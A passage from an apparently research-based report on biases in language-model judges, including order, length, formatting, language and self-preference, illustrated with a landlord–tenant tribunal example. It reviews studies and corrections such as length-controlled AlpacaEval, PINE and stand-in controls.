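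PINE also reduced the accuracy of eight of the nine models on RewardBench's hard chat comparisons, many of which pair a good answer with a superficially attractive bad one. Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes answered the user's question instead of comparing the two answers. Lower accuracy on such pairs would matter in a dispute where the weaker submission is better written. PINE roughly doubled the running time. It also needs access to a model's internal calculations, so a tribunal could not apply it to a model available only through a company's online service.

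Wang and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which they stopped the second answer from drawing on the first but left the position encoding unchanged. If one-way reading were the only cause, this should have removed the bias. Instead, Llama 3 8B's bias reversed to favour the second answer. Its accuracy on the mathematics and coding pairs was 43.7% when the better answer came first and 66.7% when it came second. Qwen 1.5 7B's bias towards the first answer grew, with accuracies of 60.7% and 44.1%. One-way reading therefore affects the verdict, but it is not the whole cause. The position encoding cannot simply favour the nearest text either, because then both models should have favoured the second answer. Some of the effect may come from running the models in a way they were not trained for.

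Prompt repetition, which means giving the model the same prompt twice in a row, provides indirect evidence for commercial models. Every token in the second copy can draw on the entire first copy, so the mask hides much less. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports better accuracy in 47 of 70 tests on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, and worse accuracy in none. This suggests that one-way reading lowers these models' accuracy, but the tests did not measure the effect of swapping two texts.

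### What training contributes

One-way reading alone cannot explain why some judge models favour the first answer and others the second. Within the Qwen 1.5 family, Wang and colleagues found that the two smallest models favoured the second answer and the two largest favoured the first. Larger models usually have more layers, so this fits the prediction that deeper models favour early text, but size also changes what a model learns.

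Wu and colleagues tested the effect of training data directly in their small networks. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends when the matching item was always at the start or the end during training, and to favour the middle when it was always in the middle. A network with only the causal mask could learn a preference for the start, but not for the end.

The same is true of larger models that search for relevant passages. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), researchers trained one version of a small Qwen 3 model on examples with the relevant text at the beginning of a passage and another on examples with it at the end. On a standard measure of search quality, the first version scored 0.672 on questions whose answers came early and 0.407 on questions whose answers came late. The second scored 0.415 and 0.702. Training on examples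 with the relevant text spread evenly across positions weakened the preference. Training data can therefore reverse a search model's position bias, which makes it plausible that it does the same in judge models.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen 3 model that was almost unaffected by position in English was noticeably affected in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The causal mask and the position encoding are the same in every language, so the difference probably comes from training, though the same text may also take up more tokens in some languages.

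Reward models, which developers use to score answers when they train chatbots, also show position bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found it in every reward model tested. Most favoured the first option, but DeBERTa, an older design without a causal mask, strongly favoured the last, so position bias can occur without a causal mask. Removing internal signals that carried information about position often reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

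Explanations for these habits in judge models are still conjecture. People often put important points at the beginning or end of a text, and Wu and colleagues suggest that models may learn to expect this. The human preferences used in training could also contain an order effect, if the people comparing answers tended to choose the one they read first. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a judge model on the same comparisons, with the preferred answer mostly first for one copy and mostly second for the other. Training a model specifically to judge answers does not by itself remove the bias, since *JudgeLM* (2023), which was trained this way, still preferred the first answer.

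### Can written reasoning entrench a first impression?

Many judge models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This could reduce the effect of order, because the model can draw on both submissions in full as it writes each token. But it also draws on the reasoning it has already written. If it begins by writing that the landlord's account is well documented, the verdict will depend partly on that sentence, and the model may spend the rest of its reasoning defending it.

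The evidence is mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models on choices between economic options, with and without having them write an explanation first. With explanations, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B, it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. The paper suggests that the explanations may lock in or rationalize an early leaning. The models' choices also became less random overall, which may account for part of the increase.

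Models with a built-in reasoning mode have done better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that with this mode on, judge models were more consistent when the answers were swapped. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found less bias in the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 than in the standard version, and found that position barely affected DeepSeek V4 even without reasoning. Training a model to reason at length may teach it to go back over both texts, whereas asking a small model for an explanation may only produce a justification. This would fit these results, but GPT-5.4 also reasons before answering and was among the less balanced models in the tests described earlier.

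These comparisons switch the model's reasoning entirely on or off, so none of them shows that an early impression causes the later verdict. A more direct test would keep both submissions and their order fixed, write the first sentence of the reasoning for the model, and vary only which party that sentence favours. If the verdict changed to match the party favoured, the model would be building on its first impression rather than reconsidering it.

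## Does the longer submission win?

Longer texts often win comparisons, but they also tend to contain more information. When researchers pad a text without adding substance, some recent judge models favour the padded version, while others show no preference or slightly favour the shorter one. Text that only seems informative may be a bigger problem than length, because it can mislead a judge model even when both texts are equally long.

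### Padding, detail and new evidence

Suppose a landlord claims £600 for a stained carpet and expands a one-page submission to three pages. The extra pages might repeat the claim in different words, which is padding. They might give more detail on the same point, such as the size of the stain and the day the landlord noticed it. Or they might add new evidence, such as an inventory the tenant signed when she moved in.

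A preference for the longer submission is plainly a bias only when the extra text is padding. If the extra text is an inventory, it bears on the merits, and a judge model should give it weight. Detail is harder to classify because it can make an account easier to check, but a party can also add it without having any evidence for it. The result of a length test therefore depends on what the researchers add, and few tests separate padding cleanly from detail.

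### The first tests and the AlpacaEval correction

The earliest well-known test used answers lengthened almost entirely by repetition. Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A five-item list, for example, became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the repetitive version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

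Length also distorted AlpacaEval, a ranking in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with its own answers to the same requests. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could easily exploit this by changing the chatbot's instructions. GPT-4 Turbo's usual answers score 50% by definition, because they are compared with themselves. When told to be concise but include all necessary information, the model won only 22.9% of comparisons, and when asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. Some of this difference may reflect quality, since the concise answers could have left out something useful and the detailed ones could have added it.

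Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a formula to the verdicts:

chance of winning = logistic(difference between the models + φ · tanh(difference in length ÷ its standard deviation) + adjustment for the request)

The logistic function is the same curve as in the earlier example about order, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating the probability gives the corrected win rate. Suppose the difference between the models is 0.2, φ is 1, the adjustment for the request is zero and one answer is longer by one standard deviation. The longer answer then has a 72% chance of winning, which falls to 55% after the correction.

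With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% with the concise instructions to 51.6% with the detailed ones. The ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement could be chance. Open models trained on preferences fell furthest in the ranking, which fits the suspicion that some developers had been exploiting the judge model's bias toward longer answers.

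The correction treats any effect of length as unwanted, although Xu and colleagues proved that verdicts alone cannot separate a preference for length from better content. This weakness can also inflate a score. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the competing answer and about as long. The basic formula attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a restriction on φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. Ordinary changes in length also still affect corrected scores. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested.

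The bigger limitation for disputes is that the correction applies to an average over hundreds of requests, so it cannot show whether length changed the verdict in a particular case. A tribunal could use a value of φ estimated from other cases, but it would then deduct as much from a submission full of receipts as from an equally long one full of repetition.

### Padded and shortened versions of the same answer

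Soumik's controlled dataset tests for length bias with 50 padded pairs and 25 shortened ones. For the padded pairs, a model expanded short answers with instructions to add no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. For the shortened pairs, the full answers averaged 485 words and the cut versions 182. A positive bias score means the judge model favoured the longer text.

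| Judge model | Bias score on padded pairs | Bias score when told to reason step by step | Complete text chosen over shortened text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

The percentages in the last column are for the basic prompt, like the first column of scores.

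The two tests need to be read together. A judge model that always chose the longer text would score perfectly on the shortened pairs, so that test cannot reveal length bias. A model that ignored both length and content would score about zero on the padded pairs and look unbiased, but it would choose the complete text only about half the time. A good judge would score near zero on padding and choose the complete text in a high percentage of pairs. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to this with the basic prompt. The other three models favored complete texts but also favored padded ones.

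A model that always chose the longer text would score +1. A score of +0.44 means the longer text won 22 more verdicts than the shorter one across 50 pairs, and a lead that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter text by only six verdicts, which could easily be due to chance. With only 25 shortened pairs, a model that wrongly chose the shortened text one time in ten would still have about a 7% chance of making no mistakes.

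The pairs also had flaws. In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the expansion was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored the verdicts by actual length. The longer text came first in the other 34, so a model that always chose the first text would score +0.36 even if length had no effect on its choices. But when Soumik presented the pairs in both orders, the scores changed by no more than 0.16, so order cannot fully explain the results for Llama 3.3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The expansions may also have been more than padding, since a reader might find some of the added elaboration helpful. A model wrote all of them, so wordiness in human writing may have a different effect.

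Asking the models to reason step by step strengthened the preference for longer text in four of the five and left it unchanged in Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o went from almost neutral to +0.26. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompt may lead a model to see the longer answer as more thorough. A tribunal that asks a model to reason carefully might therefore introduce a length bias.

### How training can create a taste for length

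The most likely source of length bias is the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will choose. People often prefer longer answers, sometimes for good reasons, so the model can improve its predictions by favoring longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text made them no more helpful.

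*One Bias After Another* tested this shortcut in five reward models, using school mathematics problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Each model had to score a correct solution higher than an incorrect one of about 180 words. The correct solution was either concise (about 170 words) or verbose (about 480 words). A model that judged only correctness would do equally well with both versions.

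| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than guessing when the solutions were of similar length. It reached 84% accuracy only when the correct solution was also much longer, so it was apparently judging by length. The four newer models showed the opposite bias. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models often chose a concise wrong solution over a verbose correct one.

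The correction in the last column works inside the reward model. The model represents each answer as a list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from it. The researchers averaged these lists over verbose correct solutions and over concise correct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for verbosity. They scaled this direction to length one, called it p, and removed it from every new answer:

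corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The correction reduced the penalty for verbosity in the newer models and removed DeBERTa's preference for it, though the improvement for Skywork Llama 8B was too small to be statistically significant. The correction also worked on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models. There, the correlation between length and DeBERTa's scores fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models fell by less than a percentage point.

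The newer models penalized verbose mathematics, but they still tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2. That correlation alone doesn't show that they favoured length, because the longer answers in that collection may have been better.

These results show how a preference for length can arise and how an attempt to remove it can overcorrect. The study did not test judge models, so it does not show that the same thing happened in GPT-4o or Gemini. Judge models may well have acquired a similar preference, because they are usually chatbots trained with the help of reward models. Like PINE, the method for making attention symmetrical, the correction requires access to a model's internal calculations.

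### Answers that seem informative but are wrong

A language model may prefer longer text partly because it offers more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes earlier work that divided an answer's chance of winning into its desirability, which does not depend on length, and its "information mass", which does. Longer answers won mainly because they had more information mass. Information mass is a statistical measure and does not reflect whether the information is true.

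Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, examined what happens when the more informative answer is wrong. Judge models compared two answers to a question about an image, and in one example the question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the image did not show the name, while the other invented a name and claimed it was on a bench. The judge model chose the invented name, although when asked the question directly it recognized that the name was not visible.

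To measure this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. They then compared the judge models' accuracy on pairs where people had preferred the more informative answer with their accuracy on pairs where people had preferred the less informative one. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences in 85.3% of the first group but only 26.3% of the second. This 59-point gap is their measure of "informativeness bias". The same comparison for longer and shorter answers gave a gap of 33 points.

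When the test was repeated on pairs of almost equal length, the informativeness gap shrank but remained large. It fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across four models and two sets of questions, the remaining gap ranged from 26 to 45.5 points.

Some of the remaining gap may have other causes. GPT-4o both decided which answers were informative and served as one of the judges, so its verdicts may partly reflect its own consistent preferences. The pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer may also have been harder to judge, but difficulty alone should push accuracy towards 50%, and GPT-4o's was far below that. The judge models' instructions also contributed, because they listed depth and level of detail among the criteria. A tribunal has no reason to reward detail for its own sake and could leave those criteria out.

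The judge models also made little use of the image. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66.5% with it and 65.5% without it. When GPT-4o had to correct both answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected version, its accuracy in the misleading cases rose from 26% to 45%. A judge model would make a similar mistake in a tenancy dispute if it accepted the landlord's detailed account of the lease without checking it against the lease. No one has shown that judge models do this as often with written exhibits as with images, and reading a clause may be easier for them than interpreting a photograph.

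### Length in real arguments

Evidence from arguments written by people is closer to a dispute, but it is less controlled. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change their minds. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the original poster and the other had not. Eight models, playing the role of the original poster, read each reply separately and decided whether it would change their view.

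Chen and colleagues measured nine textual features, of which reply length was the strongest positive predictor of persuasion for both models and people. The odds ratios were 1.36 for models and 1.46 for people, where a ratio above 1 means that longer replies persuaded more often. The longer replies may have contained better arguments, so these results do not establish length bias in either group. They do suggest that replacing the model with a human decision-maker would not remove the influence of length.

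Models and people differed more in how they responded to the length of the original post. A longer post made both harder to persuade, but the effect was over three times as strong for the models. By analogy, a short reply might be less likely to persuade a judge model after a long opening submission. The analogy is loose, because the models in this study were defending a view as their own, which a judge model should not do.

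### Ten pages against one

Suppose a landlord's solicitor files ten pages and the tenant writes a one-page personal account. If the landlord wins, that may be the right result, because the ten pages may contain evidence that the tenant's page does not answer. Soumik's shortened pairs suggest that judge models are good at noticing when one text covers more than another, but each pair consisted of two versions of the same answer. The tenant's page is not a shortened version of the landlord's filing, and it may contain the evidence that decides the case, such as a dated photograph showing the stain before she moved in.

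The evidence does support a narrower concern, that with some judge models, repetition and elaboration could help the solicitor even if they add nothing to the merits. A detailed but mistaken account might also beat a brief and accurate one, even when both parties are held to the same length limit. Page limits, discussed later among the remedies, can therefore address only part of the problem.

We don't know how large the effect would be. Soumik's padded answers averaged 178 words, whereas ten pages might contain 4,000 or more, and the gap in length would be ten to one instead of about three to one. The AlpacaEval formula assumes that the effect levels off as the gap grows, but no one has tested this assumption on long submissions. These studies also don't separate the effect of length from the effect of having more legal arguments, which tests on opposing legal arguments examine more directly.

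Efforts to stop newer reward models from favouring length led them to choose wrong answers because the right ones were wordy. This is another reason not to mark down the longer submission automatically.

A tribunal could learn more by testing the case itself. It could condense the landlord's ten pages to two, keeping every fact, exhibit and argument, and run each version several times against the tenant's account. If the landlord usually wins with the long version and usually loses with the short one, the extra words are affecting the verdict without adding to the merits.

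## Do models favour polished text and text like their own?

In recent tests, most judge models preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. Many also favoured English answers over those in other languages, and AI-written text over human writing. The evidence that a judge model favours its own text over another model's is weaker, because much of the apparent preference disappears once researchers allow for poor judgment on hard questions. All these tests used short texts such as chatbot answers, exam questions and product descriptions, so they show what could happen in a dispute but not how often.

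### Layout

Format bias is a preference for one layout over another when the content is the same. Soumik's controlled dataset tests for it with pairs that compare plain prose with Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type that many chatbots use by default. The score is averaged over both orders of presentation, and a positive score means the judge model favoured the Markdown version.

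| Judge model | All topics | Mathematics and reasoning | Creative writing | Markdown chosen on 30 pairs also shown to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |

A strong preference for Markdown is not a bias if Markdown really is easier to use. To check this, Soumik and one volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. Overall, they picked Markdown 57% of the time, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The margin of error on the 57% is about 13 percentage points, so even the top of that range is well below the rate for the two Gemini models. However, the sample was only two people, one of whom designed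 the study.

The last column also needs careful interpretation. The judge models could call a tie, and neither person did. Llama 3.3 chose Markdown in 73% of the pairs and prose in 3%, a much stronger preference than the human split of 57 to 43. It is also stronger than Llama's overall score of +0.40, perhaps because the Markdown version came first in the original pairs.

The preference for Markdown was generally strongest for technical questions and weakest for creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may help readers of technical answers. Each topic score comes from only 20 comparisons, so the differences between topics are rough estimates. A submission in a tenancy dispute could resemble either technical or creative writing, because an account of moving out is a narrative, while a record of rent payments is easier to read as a list.

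Asking the models to reason step by step lowered format bias to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. The same prompt also shifted Claude's preference slightly towards longer answers, so changing a prompt can reduce one bias while increasing another.

A solicitor's submission will often have numbered headings, while a tenant's may be a single block of text. Headings can legitimately help the solicitor's client if they let the judge model find evidence it would otherwise miss, but they should not help if the model finds the same evidence in both layouts. Soumik's pairs come close to testing the second case, because the content was the same and short enough to read in full.

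### Language

*Fairness or Fluency?* examined whether judge models treat languages equally. The researchers took multiple-choice exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages and paired each question's correct answer with a wrong one. They then asked seven judge models to pick the better answer and ignore the language.

When both answers were in the same language, the models were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two models did little better than guessing. The amount of text available for training cannot fully explain this, because the models did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which are more common online. The gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. If both parties write in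 Yoruba, the lower accuracy makes a wrong verdict more likely but favours neither side.

In a second experiment, one answer was in English and the other in a different language. The researchers measured the preference for English as

accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

A model that scored 85% in the first case and 70% in the second would have a preference of 15 points. When the question was in English, most models favoured the English answer. When the question was in the other language, results varied. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus, a model trained to judge in many languages, almost always favoured the language of the question.

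If a landlord writes in English and a tenant writes in Portuguese, some judge models might favour the landlord because of the language alone. How much they do so might depend on the language in which the tribunal poses the question. However, the exam answers were much shorter than tribunal submissions, and each exam question had one correct answer.

Scoring each submission separately may not help. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites several earlier studies in which judge models gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports consistently higher scores for such text. It also points out that tests of pairwise accuracy cannot detect this kind of shift. For example, if a model adds half a point to every answer in Swahili, the ranking of two Swahili answers stays the same, but a party writing in Swahili would gain an advantage over one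 writing in English.

### Does predictability explain the preference for English?

A judge model might favour English simply because English text is more familiar to it. Perplexity measures this familiarity. It is low when the model finds a text predictable and high when the text surprises it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token i, given all earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave every token a probability of one in ten.

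A correct answer can have high perplexity just because the model would have phrased it differently. To reduce this problem, *Fairness or Fluency?* first had each judge model answer the question in its own words. GPT-4.1 then fitted the two exam answers into that phrasing, and the study calculated perplexity only over the words that carried the answer.

M-Prometheus tended to favour the more predictable answer, the one with lower perplexity, but the correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. Even for the same difference in perplexity, it was more inclined to choose an English answer when the competing answer was in Chinese than when that answer was also in English.

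The researchers then compared two regressions, one that predicted preference from perplexity alone and one that also included the languages of the two answers. Adding the languages improved the prediction most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. Perplexity therefore seems to explain only part of the language bias. The researchers acknowledge that their perplexity figures are somewhat noisy, which would understate the importance of perplexity and overstate that of language.

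### Non-native writing, dialect and spelling

The two sides of a dispute probably differ more often in how they write a language than in which language they use. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) compared how native speakers and six language models rated texts by learners of Japanese. Both groups rated the learners lower than native writers, most of all for fluency. The lower fluency ratings may be accurate, since learners' texts often are less fluent. But the models also rated the learners lower for competence and warmth, although only their language showed that they were not native speakers.

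A judge model that treats poor grammar as a sign of low competence might also treat it as a sign of unreliability. The Japanese study did not test this, and its raters did not compare opposing accounts. None of the studies covered here measures how non-native writing, dialect or spelling errors affect a judge model's verdict in a dispute. A researcher could test this fairly simply by adding typical learner errors to one submission, without changing any facts, and seeing whether the verdict changed.

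The Japanese study notes that more and more learners use chatbots to correct their writing. This may remove the penalty for errors, but it turns the tenant's own words into AI-written text, which judge models respond to differently.

### The claim that models favour themselves

Self-preference is a judge model's preference for text written by itself or its model family beyond what quality justifies. An influential early study was *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reports that the study used summaries of news articles and found that a model's ability to recognize its own summaries correlated with its preference for them. This suggested that judge models identify who wrote a text and score their own higher.

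Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a simpler explanation, which *Fairness or Fluency?* summarizes. They found that judge models favour text they can predict well (text with low perplexity), whoever wrote it. A model can usually predict its own text well because it generated that text by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability. The model may therefore prefer its own text without recognizing it.

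These explanations have different consequences for the parties. If judge models recognize and favour their own text, a landlord gains by drafting with the model that will decide the case. If they favour familiar text, he could also gain by using a different model that writes in a similar style, or by writing in that style himself. A tenant who writes in an unusual style could be at a disadvantage under either explanation.

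There is also an obvious objection to many measurements of self-preference. A good model may choose its own answers more often because they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, addressed this by comparing a judge model's verdicts with "gold" verdicts that combined the votes of three other strong models. Their measure is

self-preference = share of wins the judge gives its own answers − share the gold verdicts give them

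In one comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers. It gave them 52.3% of the wins, while the gold verdicts gave them 54.5%. Llama, as judge, gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, so comparing the two judges without the gold verdicts would have suggested that Qwen favoured itself. The gold verdicts are imperfect too, and matched people's choices in 74 of 100 comparisons that Chen and colleagues checked.

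Some models seem to underrate their own answers, while others overrate them. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten models judged answers to a set of difficult chatbot requests, including their own answers. GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the other judges did on average, and GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. Part of each gap may reflect the other judges' biases. Still, because the gaps run in opposite directions, it is unsafe to assume that every judge model favours itself.

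Chen and colleagues also looked for causes of self-preference. When another model rewrote both answers in the same style, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, so much of it seems to have come from style. Training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. Judge models also gave more attention to their own answers than to the other model's, but this does not establish that attention caused the preference.

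### Comparing each judge with a stand-in

Even when gold verdicts show that a judge model was wrong to choose its own answer, it may have done so by mistake rather than out of preference. A model most often writes a bad answer when it doesn't understand the question, and it will then also struggle to recognize a better one.

Roytburg and colleagues separated mistakes from self-preference with a control. They took questions on which the judge model's answer was worse than a reference answer by another model, and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly bad answer to the same question from a third model, the stand-in, and kept the reference answer. Self-preference is the difference:

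P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses the stand-in's worse answer)

Suppose a judge model chooses its own wrong answer 50% of the time. If it also chooses the stand-in's wrong answer 50% of the time, it is bad at judging the question but has no preference for its own answer. If it chooses the stand-in's wrong answer only 30% of the time, the 20-point difference is a sign of self-preference.

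The table gives results for six of the eleven models that took two of the tests. MATH500 contains mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects.

| Judge model | MATH500: chose own wrong answer | MATH500: excess over stand-in | MMLU: chose own wrong answer | MMLU: excess over stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | −5.1 points | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
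| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | −4.7 points | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | 1.4 points | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 9.4 points | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

On MATH500, the eleven models chose their own wrong answers 39% of the time on average, but the average excess over the stand-in was only 2 points. Seven models had an excess below zero. Only the two largest Qwen models had a statistically significant excess, based on just 20 and 24 questions. Nearly all of the apparent self-preference on these problems was therefore poor judgment.

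On MMLU, the average excess was about 7 points and was statistically significant for seven of the eleven models. Roytburg and colleagues call this surprising, because MMLU questions also have definite answers. They suggest that training may have given the models a preference for certain persuasive styles, which also appear in their own answers. Across all their tests, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

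The control reversed the result on news summaries, which the original study used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own worse summaries 47% to 50% of the time, but they chose the stand-in's worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. These results depend partly on GPT-5's labels of which summaries were worse.

The test also helps to resolve a disagreement about model size. Chen and colleagues found that small models favoured themselves most. Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points, while the 14B version scored 2.1. But a judge that guesses will give its own answers half the wins, so if those answers deserve only 10%, it scores 40 points without having any preference. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed data from the same study, the smallest Qwen model chose its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and the stand-in's worse answers almost exactly as often, so it had apparently been guessing.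 The larger models did favour themselves to some extent. The 14B model chose its own worse answers 9.2 points more often than the stand-in's, and the 32B model did so 11.9 points more often.

One objection is that a judge model may choose its own wrong answer because it agrees with the conclusion, not because of how the answer is written. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with stand-ins that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar, though less precise.

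The bigger limitation for disputes is that the stand-in was also a language model. If judge models favour all AI-written text, that effect cancels out in the comparison. The test can show whether a model favours its own text over another model's, but not whether it favours AI-written text over a person's.

### AI-written text against human writing

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested this directly with 109 products from an online shop and 100 scientific papers. GPT-4 extracted the facts from each product's human-written description, without its style, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a new description from those facts. The models also wrote a new abstract for each paper from its full text. A judge model then saw each pair of human and model versions in both orders and chose which product to buy or which paper to include in a literature review.

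The judge was choosing a product or a paper, not a text, and both descriptions in a pair referred to the same item, so a preference for the AI-written version meant that the writing had changed the model's assessment of the item. Because the AI-written version might simply have been better written, Laurito and colleagues counted this preference as bias only if the models chose that version more often than people did.

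GPT-4 chose the product with GPT-4's description in 88% of comparisons, while people who expressed a preference chose it in 30%. For scientific abstracts, GPT-4 chose its own version in 77% of comparisons and people chose it in 65%. Laurito and colleagues consider the product result clear evidence of bias and the abstract result inconclusive. The human sample was small and consisted of research assistants rather than shoppers.

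GPT-3.5's choices are hard to explain as self-preference, because it apparently favoured GPT-4's writing over its own. When the alternative was a product with a human-written description, GPT-3.5 chose the product it had described in 74% of comparisons and the product GPT-4 had described in 89%.

In a later version of the study, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025, five models both wrote the texts and made the choices, and the researchers added 250 film summaries. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the published data to separate a general taste for AI-written text from a taste for a model's own text. The analysis treats the share of choices that go to an AI-written text as a sum:

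share = overall average + appeal of the writing model + choosing model's taste for AI text + γ, if both are the same model

The last term, γ, is the extra share a text gets because the model that wrote it is also the judge. For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones in 78.8% of comparisons and other models' descriptions over human ones in 77.5%, so γ was 1.3 points. It was −1.0 points for abstracts, 5.4 for films and 1.9 overall (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). None of these values is clearly different from zero. By comparison, each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

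This analysis would probably have detected a γ of about 3.4 points or more, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Order effects could also have hidden a preference. When Llama 3.1 70B compared its own product descriptions with human ones, order decided 72% of the cases, against 26% when it compared other models' descriptions with human ones. This lowered its preference for its own descriptions from 83% to 63%. Żatuchin found similar distortions in both directions, and they cancelled out on average in the cases that could be checked.

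An older study by Tan and colleagues (2024) appears to contradict this result. Żatuchin applied the same analysis to their data and found a γ of 14.8 points. In Tan's study, models answered questions using two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. A passage that a model writes itself is likely to repeat what it learned in training, so the model may have relied on the passage because the two agreed. In the product test, both texts described the same item using the same facts, so agreement could have had much less effect.

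People do not seem to share the models' strong preference for AI-written text. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters who did not know which texts were AI-written showed little preference between those and human-written ones. The study covered rephrasing, summaries and persuasive writing, the last of which is closer to a dispute than a product description is.

### When one party drafts with the judge's own model

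Suppose a landlord asks the model that will decide his case to write his submission from his notes, while the tenant writes hers without help. Their evidence is equally good, and the model rules for the landlord.

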